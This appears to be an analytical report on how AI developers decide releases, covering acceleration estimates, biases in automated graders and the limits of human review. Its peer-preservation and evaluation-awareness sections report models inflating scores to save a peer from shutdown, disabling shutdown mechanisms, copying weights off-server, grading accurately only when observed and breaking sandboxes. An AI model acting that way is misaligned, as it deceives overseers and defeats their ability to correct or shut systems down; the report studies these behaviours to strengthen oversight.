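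The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from informal polls and interviews, so METR's objections to the earlier survey apply here too.

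Even a reliable productivity figure would not settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to convert it into a rate of progress. Research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments, so a team that works four times as fast will not necessarily make four times the progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times and disputes it, guessing that about five times would be enough if every researcher worked that much faster. A twelvefold gain would be well below the threshold for doubling progress on Anthropic's estimate but far above it on Redwood's.

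Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), after determining that using the model internally did not double overall progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 against this determination. That estimate is almost the same as METR's, and both intervals include 2, so much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Most of the repeated calculations gave less than 2, so on that measure alone, progress had probably not doubled. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic needed to be able to rule out a doubling, and a chance of roughly one in three is much too high for that.

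METR's measurements partly support Anthropic's position. The estimate of 1.9 included the company's newest internal model, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate had been about 1.7 without the latest internal models. METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. It found the early version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz accepts this, but points out that a doubling of progress also meets the threshold and is much easier to reach than full automation. He also suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the released model to keep it below a doubling, though his only evidence is the difference between the versions.

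The index could also exaggerate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caution that progress might be faster only on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not on messier work. METR's team disagreed among themselves about some of the findings. Mowshowitz himself later allowed that the steeper trend might partly reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, since the two companies' latest models had nearly equal scores on Epoch's original index.

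Other evidence supported the critics. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to halt progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from its report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. METR had also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

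Outsiders cannot weigh all of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too.

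The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, but it pointed to future models and did not concede that Mythos 5.2 had already doubled progress. It also warned investors that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. That is a good reason not to rely on a central estimate slightly below 2, especially one from a trend that is still getting steeper.

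### What published cases leave out

The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can release a model on the strength of good scores even when some of its own experts have doubts. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can also cancel a release a few weeks before the planned date. These two cases are little evidence of how often either happens.

OpenAI would need to compare launches that testers doubted with launches they didn't to know how much weight those doubts deserve. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. Testers' unease would be a very good warning if they had felt it only about the April update, but a poor one if they had felt it about all five and only one went badly wrong. OpenAI's account describes only the doubts about the April update. OpenAI wrote it a week after the launch, when the outcome was known and users' complaints of flattery had made a vague remark about tone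 easy to remember as a warning.

Published cases also overrepresent failures and refusals. Users noticed the sycophancy within days, so OpenAI had to explain it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was news, and it let OpenAI show that its standards were high. Nobody has much reason to write about how a decision was made when the scores were good, the testers were content and nothing went wrong, or when reviewers corrected a misleading score before it did any harm. Counting the published cases would therefore make human review look either less effective or more forceful than it usually is.

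Even the record of decisions not to release a model is incomplete. METR's report on Anthropic mentions an unreleased model from 2022 as well as the three recent internal ones. A company may keep a model internal because it failed a test, cost too much to run or had a better successor nearly ready, and outsiders wouldn't know which unless the company announced it.

Even a full record of every launch would not show what people would have done with different scores. If the offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update had been mediocre, OpenAI might have launched it anyway on the users' ratings, or it might have taken the testers more seriously. An estimate of 2.1 for Mythos 5.2, well within the reported interval, might have led Anthropic to declare the threshold met before the release instead of the day after. Anthropic might still have released the model, since its policy no longer requires a pause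 at a threshold. It also kept the model on the market after announcing that the model had met the threshold.

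## How biased automated scores are when tested

Researchers can test graders directly and measure the errors in their scores, although nobody can rerun those release decisions with a better grader. Much of this work concerns self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, too favourably. This matters to developers because they often use their own models as graders.

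Self-preference is hard to detect from scores alone. If a grader gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's answers a 7, it may be favouring its own answers, or they may be better. Equal averages don't rule out self-preference either, because the grader may be scoring its own worse answers too generously. Researchers therefore need to control for quality, which they can do by showing the grader the same text under different authors' names or by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts.

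### Changing the author's name

In a label-swap test, a grader scores the same transcript twice, and the prompt names a different author each time. The text does not change, so its quality cannot explain a difference between the average scores.

Anthropic tests whether its models rate transcripts more favourably when the prompt attributes them to Claude, because Claude Opus 4.7 did so when they were attributed to another instance of Claude. All the transcripts in the test contain unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, so the test measures leniency where it would do the most harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points more lenient, on a ten-point scale, when the prompt named Claude as the author than when it named another frontier model. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though Anthropic considers the size quite low.

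A bias of 0.1 would have changed Larch's result only if its average had been within 0.1 of the limit. The finding also has little bearing on the audit of Mythos 5.1, because the judge in that audit was Mythos 5. It matters more for later audits that use Mythos 5.1 as the judge. Even then, the effect would largely cancel out when comparing Claude models with each other, but not when comparing them with a competitor's model.

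This design can miss a bias that doesn't depend on the label. If a grader gives higher scores to the way Claude models write, it will do so under either name, and the preference will cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. A grader can therefore show a small label effect and still have a large preference for familiar prose.

### Comparing graders with human ratings

The other design uses texts that different models really wrote and treats human ratings as the measure of their quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted the following regression to AI judges' scores:

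G = α + δ + βH + γ × own + λ × family + η + ε

G is the judge's score for a text, and H is the average human rating of the same text. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. γ is the judge's self-preference, the extra points it gives its own text over another model's text that people rated equally, and λ is the same bonus for text by other models in its family. β shows how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings, and δ shows how leniently it scores all texts, whoever wrote them. The other terms are a general constant (α), an adjustment for each quality the judges rated, such as helpfulness or conciseness (η), and random error (ε).

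In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the constants are zero. If people rate the judge's own text and another model's text at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

In one study, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then judged the resulting 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their families. All of these models are now old, so the study's method is more useful today than its results for particular models.

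The self-preference effects were small in absolute terms, at around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so self-preference could have determined which of them ranked first.

These estimates depend on the assumption that the human ratings are an unbiased reference. Suppose a judge's answers really are better in some way that the raters overlook. The judge's extra points are then deserved, but the regression counts them as self-preference. The raters' agreement gives some cause for concern here. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28, although all three raters agreed in 81% of cases. (Alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a high rating.)

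The assumption can also hide self-preference. If people and the judge both overrate confident prose, and the judge writes that way, the regression counts the confidence as quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give a related example, in which a judge gives more credit for length than people do but writes short answers. The lower scores it gives its own answers for being short could then cancel out its self-preference.

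The main findings held up under several checks. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the estimates, and removing the two weakest models reduced self-preference only slightly. Replacing the human ratings with those of AI judges from other families also produced a similar pattern. This last check is good evidence that a quirk of the human raters didn't produce the result, but it can't detect a preference that all AI judges share.

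### Judges from the same provider

A preference of this kind can change which model looks safest. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 50 medical conversations, each with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A response was unsafe if it answered confidently instead of pointing out the gap, asking a question or expressing uncertainty. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own responses unsafe and came second, behind Claude Opus 4.8. Judges from the three other providers put its rate at 30%. When Afrasyab excluded the judge from each model's own provider, GPT-5.5 fell to third, behind Grok 4.3.

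General leniency accounts for about 5 points of that 16-point difference, because GPT-5.5 was also that much more lenient than the other judges towards the other three models. This leaves about 11 points for its own answers, which is not clearly different from zero for GPT-5.5 alone, given only 50 conversations. Afrasyab also tested all four providers together by comparing the true pairing of judges and models with the 23 other possible pairings. The true pairing produced the largest apparent favouritism, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the lowest p-value the test can produce with four providers, but it still isn't very strong evidence.

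The full panel of four judges produced a more stable ranking. When Afrasyab dropped each judge in turn, the models stayed in the same order, with GPT-5.5 third. GPT-5.5 came second only when it was the sole judge of its own answers.

Using a panel of automated judges does not remove leniency that the judges share. Two independent clinicians read 50 of the responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of these responses, while one clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four judges accepted.

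The measured bias also depends on which clinician is used as the reference. The clinicians differed by 18 points, more than the self-preference estimated for GPT-5.5. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous as a judge. Some of the disagreement may come from the test, because Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 different prompts in this sample were still answerable after the cut.

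### AI-written and human-written text

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, found a much larger bias when they included human-written proposals. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three AI models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek) separately wrote one-page proposals. Four scientists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

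| Reviewer | AI-written proposals | Human-written proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI reviewers and the scientists disagreed almost entirely about the AI-written proposals. They gave the human-written proposals nearly the same scores, so the AI reviewers were not lenient in general. The AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals above human-written ones by 1.1 to 1.2 points for clarity and resource planning, but by less than 0.8 points for choice of scientific methods and feasibility. The scientists often disagreed with one another, so their scores are an imperfect reference.

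Even with the authors' names hidden, both AI reviewers correctly sorted all 32 proposals into human and AI work, while the scientists identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones. But the bias may not depend on identifying AI work, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 67% of the AI-written proposals and still scored them about half a point higher on average.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that AI reviewers preferred proposals from their own vendor. Both reviewers gave ChatGPT's proposals their highest average score and Claude's their lowest among the AI-written proposals. Claude scored Claude's proposals 0.09 points higher than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT scored ChatGPT's proposals 0.03 points higher than Claude did. A small preference is therefore still possible, but the average advantage of 0.06 points for a reviewer's own vendor is far too small to distinguish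 from chance with only eight projects.

### Why the findings can all hold

A one-point preference for AI-written text and a label effect of 0.1 points are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Anthropic's test used identical text under both names, so a preference for AI-written text would have raised both scores equally. In *Play Favorites*, all the answers came from AI models, so the preference would have appeared as general leniency (δ). Only Liu and colleagues compared AI-written text with human-written text, which made the preference detectable.

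Differences in the models and tasks may also explain why the two provider results differ. Afrasyab's judges scored answers from the same models that served as judges, whereas the AI reviewers in the proposal study were about a year newer than the models that wrote the proposals. A grader may prefer its own style to that of an older model from the same company. The tasks also differed, and *Play Favorites* found that self-preference varied between tasks even for a single judge.

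Which bias matters for a release decision depends on the release rule. Larch had to stay below a fixed limit, so a grader that scores all AI models too leniently could let it pass. If the developer instead had to show that Larch was at least as honest as a competitor's model, this leniency would mostly cancel out, but a small bias toward the developer's own models could decide the result.

### When a low score means shutdown

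A grader may favor familiar prose, but its scores may also depend on how they will affect the model it is judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, although nobody had asked them to.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the supplement to the team's follow-up article, describes the scenarios in detail. In one, an AI agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain scores 20 answers by a second agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80%, and the second agent's answers deserve a lower score. The first agent can also read a record of 47 rounds of trust games between the two, which gives the second agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

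The researchers count how often the first agent raises the result above the threshold, then subtract how often it does so when the policy includes nothing about shutdown. This removes the effect of ordinary leniency and marking mistakes. The comparison works like a label swap because the answers stay fixed and only the consequences change.

Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99% with cooperative peers, but that is the maximum across all the behaviours they studied, not for inflated scores alone. The highest figures in the press are also for other behaviours. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model, to another server in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also invented technical reasons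 for marking wrong answers as correct so that its peer would pass, but Kahn gives no rate for this.

Some models inflated scores when they thought nobody was watching but graded accurately otherwise. A developer that openly checks its grader could therefore find it accurate even if its other scores are inflated. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task and said why. A refusal leaves the developer without a score, but a missing score is much easier to notice than a false one.

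Critics can reasonably object that the scenarios are staged. Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier shutdown experiments schemed to save themselves mainly because the prompts stressed how important their goal was, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts did not stress the goal. But a standard passage in those prompts did encourage the models to act independently, telling them to keep working until nothing was left to do and that they needed no permission to complete the task.

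In the follow-up, the team tried leaving this passage out. It also replaced OpenBrain with the names of real developers, paired models with peers from other families, and swapped the trust games for a history of chats about subjects such as weather and astronomy. These are sensible controls for the main objections, but the supplement describes only their designs, not their results.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, supports the direction of the original findings more strongly than their size. The replicators ran each combination of model, scenario and peer 50 times. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because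 Google had changed the model behind its public interface.

The replicators then replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI agent. The scores are wrong whatever the cause, but this result makes a general tendency to avoid causing harm a more likely explanation than loyalty between AI systems.

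Models also differ a great deal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models, which variously overrode the shutdown, refused on principle or complied fully. A developer would therefore have to test the grader it uses.

The risk to release decisions depends on how much information that grader has. A judge that receives one transcript and a scoring guide has no history with the other model and little information suggesting a shutdown. A grader that can search company files might find a plan to retire the model if it fails. Staff who check such a grader on old transcripts, where the scores have no consequences, could find it accurate and still get inflated scores before a launch.

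### Accurate scores for misleading behaviour

All these tests measure whether the score fits the text. They cannot detect the effect of evaluation awareness, because of which the text may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

Larch's grader gave it an average of 2.1, and careful readers would have given the same transcripts 2.8. Suppose that Larch also recognises many of the scenarios as tests, and that its behaviour with real customers would deserve a 3.6. The score is then 1.5 points too low, 0.7 because of the grader and 0.8 because of the test. Human review can remove at most the grader's 0.7. Comparing the grader with human ratings would not reveal the other 0.8, however many transcripts people read.

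Developers look for evaluation awareness mainly in what models write. In the Mythos 5.1 audit, the judge scored transcripts for speculation that the model might be in a test, and Mythos 5.1 scored similarly to previous models. Anthropic warns that flaws in its simulated computer systems can reveal the test to a model. It also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a transcript that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

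Models may learn to think about graders during training. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Such reasoning appeared in most of the long coding episodes at the start of this training, and in about 5% of the alignment and harmlessness episodes by the end. Anthropic is more worried about the alignment and harmlessness episodes despite their lower rate, because awareness of alignment graders may undermine its oversight.

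*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in tests in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

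The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the model stays within limits more often, that it recognises this kind of test more often, or both. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but accepted that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, which favours the first explanation, because the extra suspicion in Mythos 5.2 did not come with a noticeably lower rate. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and both may have recognised the test without saying so.

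The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often its behaviour was misleading. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. But evaluators have very little to compare, because only 4% of cases show what the model does when it doesn't raise the possibility, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

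Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's audit also measured whether models took seriously harmful actions after deciding that their surroundings weren't real, and Mythos 5 did so significantly more often than Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. Testing such a model could make it look more dangerous than it would be in a setting it believed was real, so developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by making every score a little worse.

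Sometimes a model's behaviour seems to change little when it recognises that a test is artificial. In the follow-up on peer-preservation, agents worked with real command-line tools but a fake file of model weights. In 16 instances they inspected the file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they also discovered the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about those runs, but the team also lists role-playing as a possible explanation for peer-preservation in general, and a model that was role-playing might continue even after noticing that the setup was fake.

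Monitoring real work avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 trying to get around broken security checks in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The model was less likely to treat real work as a test, but the monitoring was still automated and could have missed cases. Monitoring also could not start until staff were using the model.

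## What a second review can and cannot correct in theory

How much of a grader's bias remains after human review depends on how heavily reviewers rely on the score and on what else they examine. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) sets up a similar problem, in which a person sees the details of a case and an AI model's verdict, then assigns the case to one of two classes. Release decisions need a slightly different setup, because graders often give numbers and the developer compares the final number with a limit.

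### How much bias gets through

Let q be the score that a model's transcripts really deserve, and b the grader's bias. The automated score s, the reviewer's own reading r and her final judgement j are then:

s = q + b + the grader's random error

r = q + the reviewer's random error

j = w·s + (1 − w)·r

Here w is the weight the reviewer gives the score. A reviewer with a weight of 0 ignores the score, and one with a weight of 1 copies it. Putting the first two lines into the third gives j = q + w·b, plus random errors that average out to zero, so the transmitted bias is w·b. Larch's grader had a bias of −0.7 and −0.4 remained after review, so the weight was 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

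Suppose another developer rates an invented model called Rowan for honesty, with higher scores being better, and releases it if the final judgement is above 7. Rowan's transcripts deserve a 6.4, but the grader scores them one point too high, at 7.4. Ignoring random errors, the reviewer's judgement is 6.4 + w, where w is the weight she gives the grader's score. With a weight of 0.5 she arrives at 6.9 and Rowan fails, but with a weight of 0.7 she arrives at 7.1 and it passes. She lowers the score from 7.4 in both cases, but this prevents the release only if the weight is 0.6 or less.

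The reviewer may also give the score more weight than she realises. If she sees the 7.4 before she reads, it might pull her own estimate from 6.4 to 6.7. She then averages 6.7 and 7.4, believing that each counts for half, and gets 7.05, so Rowan passes. The score's actual weight is 0.65, because it also influenced her own estimate.

### How far a reasonable reviewer would trust the score

A reviewer who believes that the score is unbiased should choose the weight that makes her own random error as small as possible. Call the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two random errors σₛ for the grader and σᵣ for the reviewer. If the errors are independent, the variance of her judgement is w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σᵣ², which is smallest when

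w = σᵣ² / (σₛ² + σᵣ²)

If the grader and the reviewer are equally accurate, the grader's score gets a weight of one half, and the reviewer moves halfway toward it, which Rosbach and colleagues call generally rational. If the reviewer believes the grader's typical error is 0.4 and their own is 0.6, the weight is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, and Rowan passes with a 7.09. This weighting follows correctly from the reviewer's belief about the grader, but that belief is false.

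Scoring more transcripts makes this worse, because it reduces the grader's random error but not its bias. Larch's average over 1,000 transcripts had a random error of about 0.05. If the reviewers' average over 40 transcripts were typically off by 0.3, the formula would give the score a weight of 0.97, and almost all of the grader's bias would remain.

Suspecting bias helps even when the reviewer doesn't know its direction. If she thinks the grader is typically off by about one point in either direction, she should add 1² to the grader's variance. The weight she gives the grader's score then falls to 0.36/1.52, or 0.24, and her estimate for Rowan falls to 6.64. That estimate is still too high, but it is low enough for Rowan to fail.

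If she knows that the bias is +1, she can subtract it from the score and combine the result, 6.4, with her own reading. Her judgement is then right on average whatever weight she uses. She can also go back to a weight of 0.69 on the score, which gives her a typical error of 0.33, compared with 0.6 from her own reading alone. A known bias therefore does no harm, and discarding the score because of it would waste information.

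Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When asked for an overall score from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini missed the human reviewers' average by about 1.87 points, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 rejected papers. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict past human scores from GPT-5-mini's separate ratings of ten aspects of each paper, such as its originality, which reduced the error to about 0.70. Some of the gain presumably came from having ten ratings instead of one, but a grader that recommends nearly everything can evidently still be informative after calibration. The calibration required thousands of earlier human judgements, which a developer testing for a new kind of misbehaviour won't have.

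### Transcripts that nobody reads

So far the reviewer has read a fair sample of the transcripts. Suppose instead that reviewers read only the transcripts the grader flags. A developer has 4,100 transcripts, about as many as in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, and 1% (41) contain seriously bad behaviour. The grader flags 60% of the bad ones, about 25, and never flags a good one. These rates are invented. The reviewers will agree with every flag and may conclude that the grader is excellent, but they won't see the other 16 or so bad transcripts, which are among the 4,075 it didn't flag.

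The developer then has someone read 200 unflagged transcripts chosen at random. About 0.4% of the unflagged transcripts are bad, so the chance that she finds none is roughly (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰, or 45%. She would have to read about 700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 200 is weak reassurance, since that result is statistically compatible with as many as 60 bad transcripts among all the unflagged ones.

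Finding even one bad transcript would be much more informative, because one in 200 suggests about 20 in 4,075, which is close to the true number. But the reviewer may never check the unflagged transcripts. If the grader also flagged 5% of the good transcripts, there would be about 203 false alarms in addition to the 25 bad transcripts it correctly flagged, and a reviewer with time for 200 transcripts would read only flagged ones.

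Tan and colleagues worked out which aspects people should rate when human effort is limited and an AI rating is always available. Under their assumptions, these are the aspects on which human ratings vary in ways that the AI rating doesn't track, provided that this variation matters for the outcome. A large but constant gap between the AI and human ratings doesn't justify adding a human rating, because a regression can remove it. With human ratings of three aspects out of ten, their predictions came within 0.013 points of those based on human ratings of all ten. This result is probably optimistic, because an AI model had extracted the human ratings from the same published reviews whose scores the researchers were predicting.

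The rule never selected ethics for people to check, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and so the human ratings hardly varied. A similar rule could miss a rare but severe fault in a model for the same reason. The researchers recommend deciding in advance that people will check such subjects. They also warn that where nobody checks, AI errors tend to repeat from case to case, unlike one person's occasional slips.

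### Two checks that miss the same faults

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a grader passes 10% of bad models and that reviewers who don't see its scores miss 20% of bad models. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 2% of bad models (10% × 20%) get through both checks. If a good score makes reviewers less careful, so that they miss 60% of the bad models the grader has passed, 6% get through. Review still catches 40% of the bad models the grader passed, but a developer who tested the two checks separately and assumed their failures were independent would expect only a third of the actual number to get through.

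The share of bad models that pass both checks can also be 6% when reviewers never see a score. Suppose one bad model in five has a subtle fault. The grader passes half of these and catches all the others, so it passes 10% of bad models. Reviewers miss 60% of the subtle faults and 10% of the obvious ones, so they pass 20% of bad models. The share that passes both is 20% × 50% × 60%, or 6%, because every bad model the grader passes has a subtle fault, which reviewers often miss too. Hiding the scores would reduce the share to 2% if seeing them had made reviewers careless, but would change nothing if the faults were hard to see.

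Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed both effects for people who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. For a group of similar cases, they write the reader's failure rate as

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails when the software is right) + P(software is wrong) × t

where t is how much more often the reader fails when the software is wrong than when it is right. If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the software is. If t is 0, the reader does equally well either way. A high t does not prove that the software misled anyone, because the group may mix easy cases that both get right with hard ones that both get wrong. Over several groups of cases, the total failure rate also rises if the software errs most often where t is highest.

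In the illustrative figures, t is 0.04 for easy cases, which are 90% of the total, and 0.5 for difficult ones. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer reduces the readers' overall failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%. A developer with limited time to improve its grader should therefore start with the behaviour on which reviewers' mistakes most closely follow the grader's, even if that behaviour is uncommon.

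Strigini and colleagues point out that better software may also make the readers less attentive. In the invented example, suppose a better grader passed 5% of bad models instead of 10%, but its reputation led reviewers to miss 60% of the bad models it passed instead of 20%. Then 3% of bad models would get through instead of 2%.

X-ray readers showed signs of both kinds of dependence. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, used 60 sets of X-rays, including 30 with cancer, and deliberately chose many cancers that the software had failed to mark. Nineteen readers who worked without the software recognised 90% of the cancers that it had marked correctly, but only 46% of those in X-rays where it had marked nothing. People and software therefore had trouble with many of the same cancers. Twenty other readers, who saw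 the software's output, recognised 21% of the cancers in the unmarked X-rays.

Excluding six of the cancers that were probably invisible on X-rays, the figures for unmarked X-rays were 54% for readers working alone and 33% for those with the software. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and the readers with software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%). Part of the 21-point difference may therefore come from who was in each group, though probably not most of it.

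Adding more reviewers helps little if they make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally accurate reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to slightly less than two.

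### Review that can only stop a release

If human reviewers see only the models that passed the automated grader, they can reject a bad model but cannot approve a good one that the grader failed. Suppose a model deserves a 7.4, but the grader scores one point too low and gives it a 6.4. A reviewer who gives the grader's score a weight of 0.3 would have rated the model 7.1 and approved it, but she never sees it. Maiorano's gate worked this way for its two worst versions, which it rolled back without requiring an engineer's opinion.

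One-sided review is reasonable when releasing a bad model would do much more harm than delaying a good one. But it can create a bias even if the grader has none. Suppose an unbiased grader makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a developer trains ten versions of a model that each have a true score of 6.4. Each version has about a 7% chance of scoring above 7, but the chance that at least one does is about 50%. A version that passes will have an average score of about 7.2, which is 0.8 too high. Reviewers who know that the grader is unbiased may trust this score, even though the developer has in effect selected the version for its error. Grading the passing version again on fresh transcripts would avoid the problem.

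Developers can also be one-sided in the other direction, by checking mainly the scores that disappoint them. Anthropic was right to investigate Claude Opus 4.5's low score on CORE-Bench. But if nobody checks surprisingly good scores as carefully, staff will correct the errors that lower a model's scores and leave those that raise them.

### When each reviewer follows the last

Several people often approve a release in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones decided. The economics paper *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates such sequences with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private hint, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person can infer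 the first one's hint, which cancels out her own, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the second, and all 100 go to A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. It occurs when a person's best choice is to follow those who went before, whatever her own information. In their simplest version, two options are equally likely to be right, each person's hint is correct with probability p, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. A cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead. In a long line of people, the probability that it settles on the right option is

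p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each person's hint is right 70% of the time, a long line of people ends up choosing correctly 75% of the time, barely better than one person alone. If they could see one another's hints, they would eventually be almost certain to choose correctly.

The order in which reviewers give their opinions also matters. If the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows, and the outcome reflects only that person's information. Suppose a grader passes a model and three managers then say in turn whether they approve. If each believes that the grader is a little more reliable than any of them, all three may approve despite private doubts, and their approvals add no information to the score. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient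 Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which limited the influence of the most senior.

The comparison with release review fails in several respects. A cascade harms people who decide later in the sequence, so it needs more than a grader and one reviewer. In Banerjee's model, two decision-makers always reach the best outcome possible without seeing each other's private information. A cascade also depends on coarse choices. None forms if people's actions respond to every small change in what they know, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey. A reviewer who writes down 6.9 after seeing a 7.4 reveals her doubts to the next reader, and she can attach the transcripts that caused them. If she only signs a form, she reveals much less.

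In these theories, a wrong cascade also results from bad luck: people know how reliable the hints are, but the first few happen to be misleading. Over many releases, such errors would fall in both directions, whereas a biased grader errs in the same direction each time. Reviewers pass that error on because they are mistaken about how reliable the grader is.

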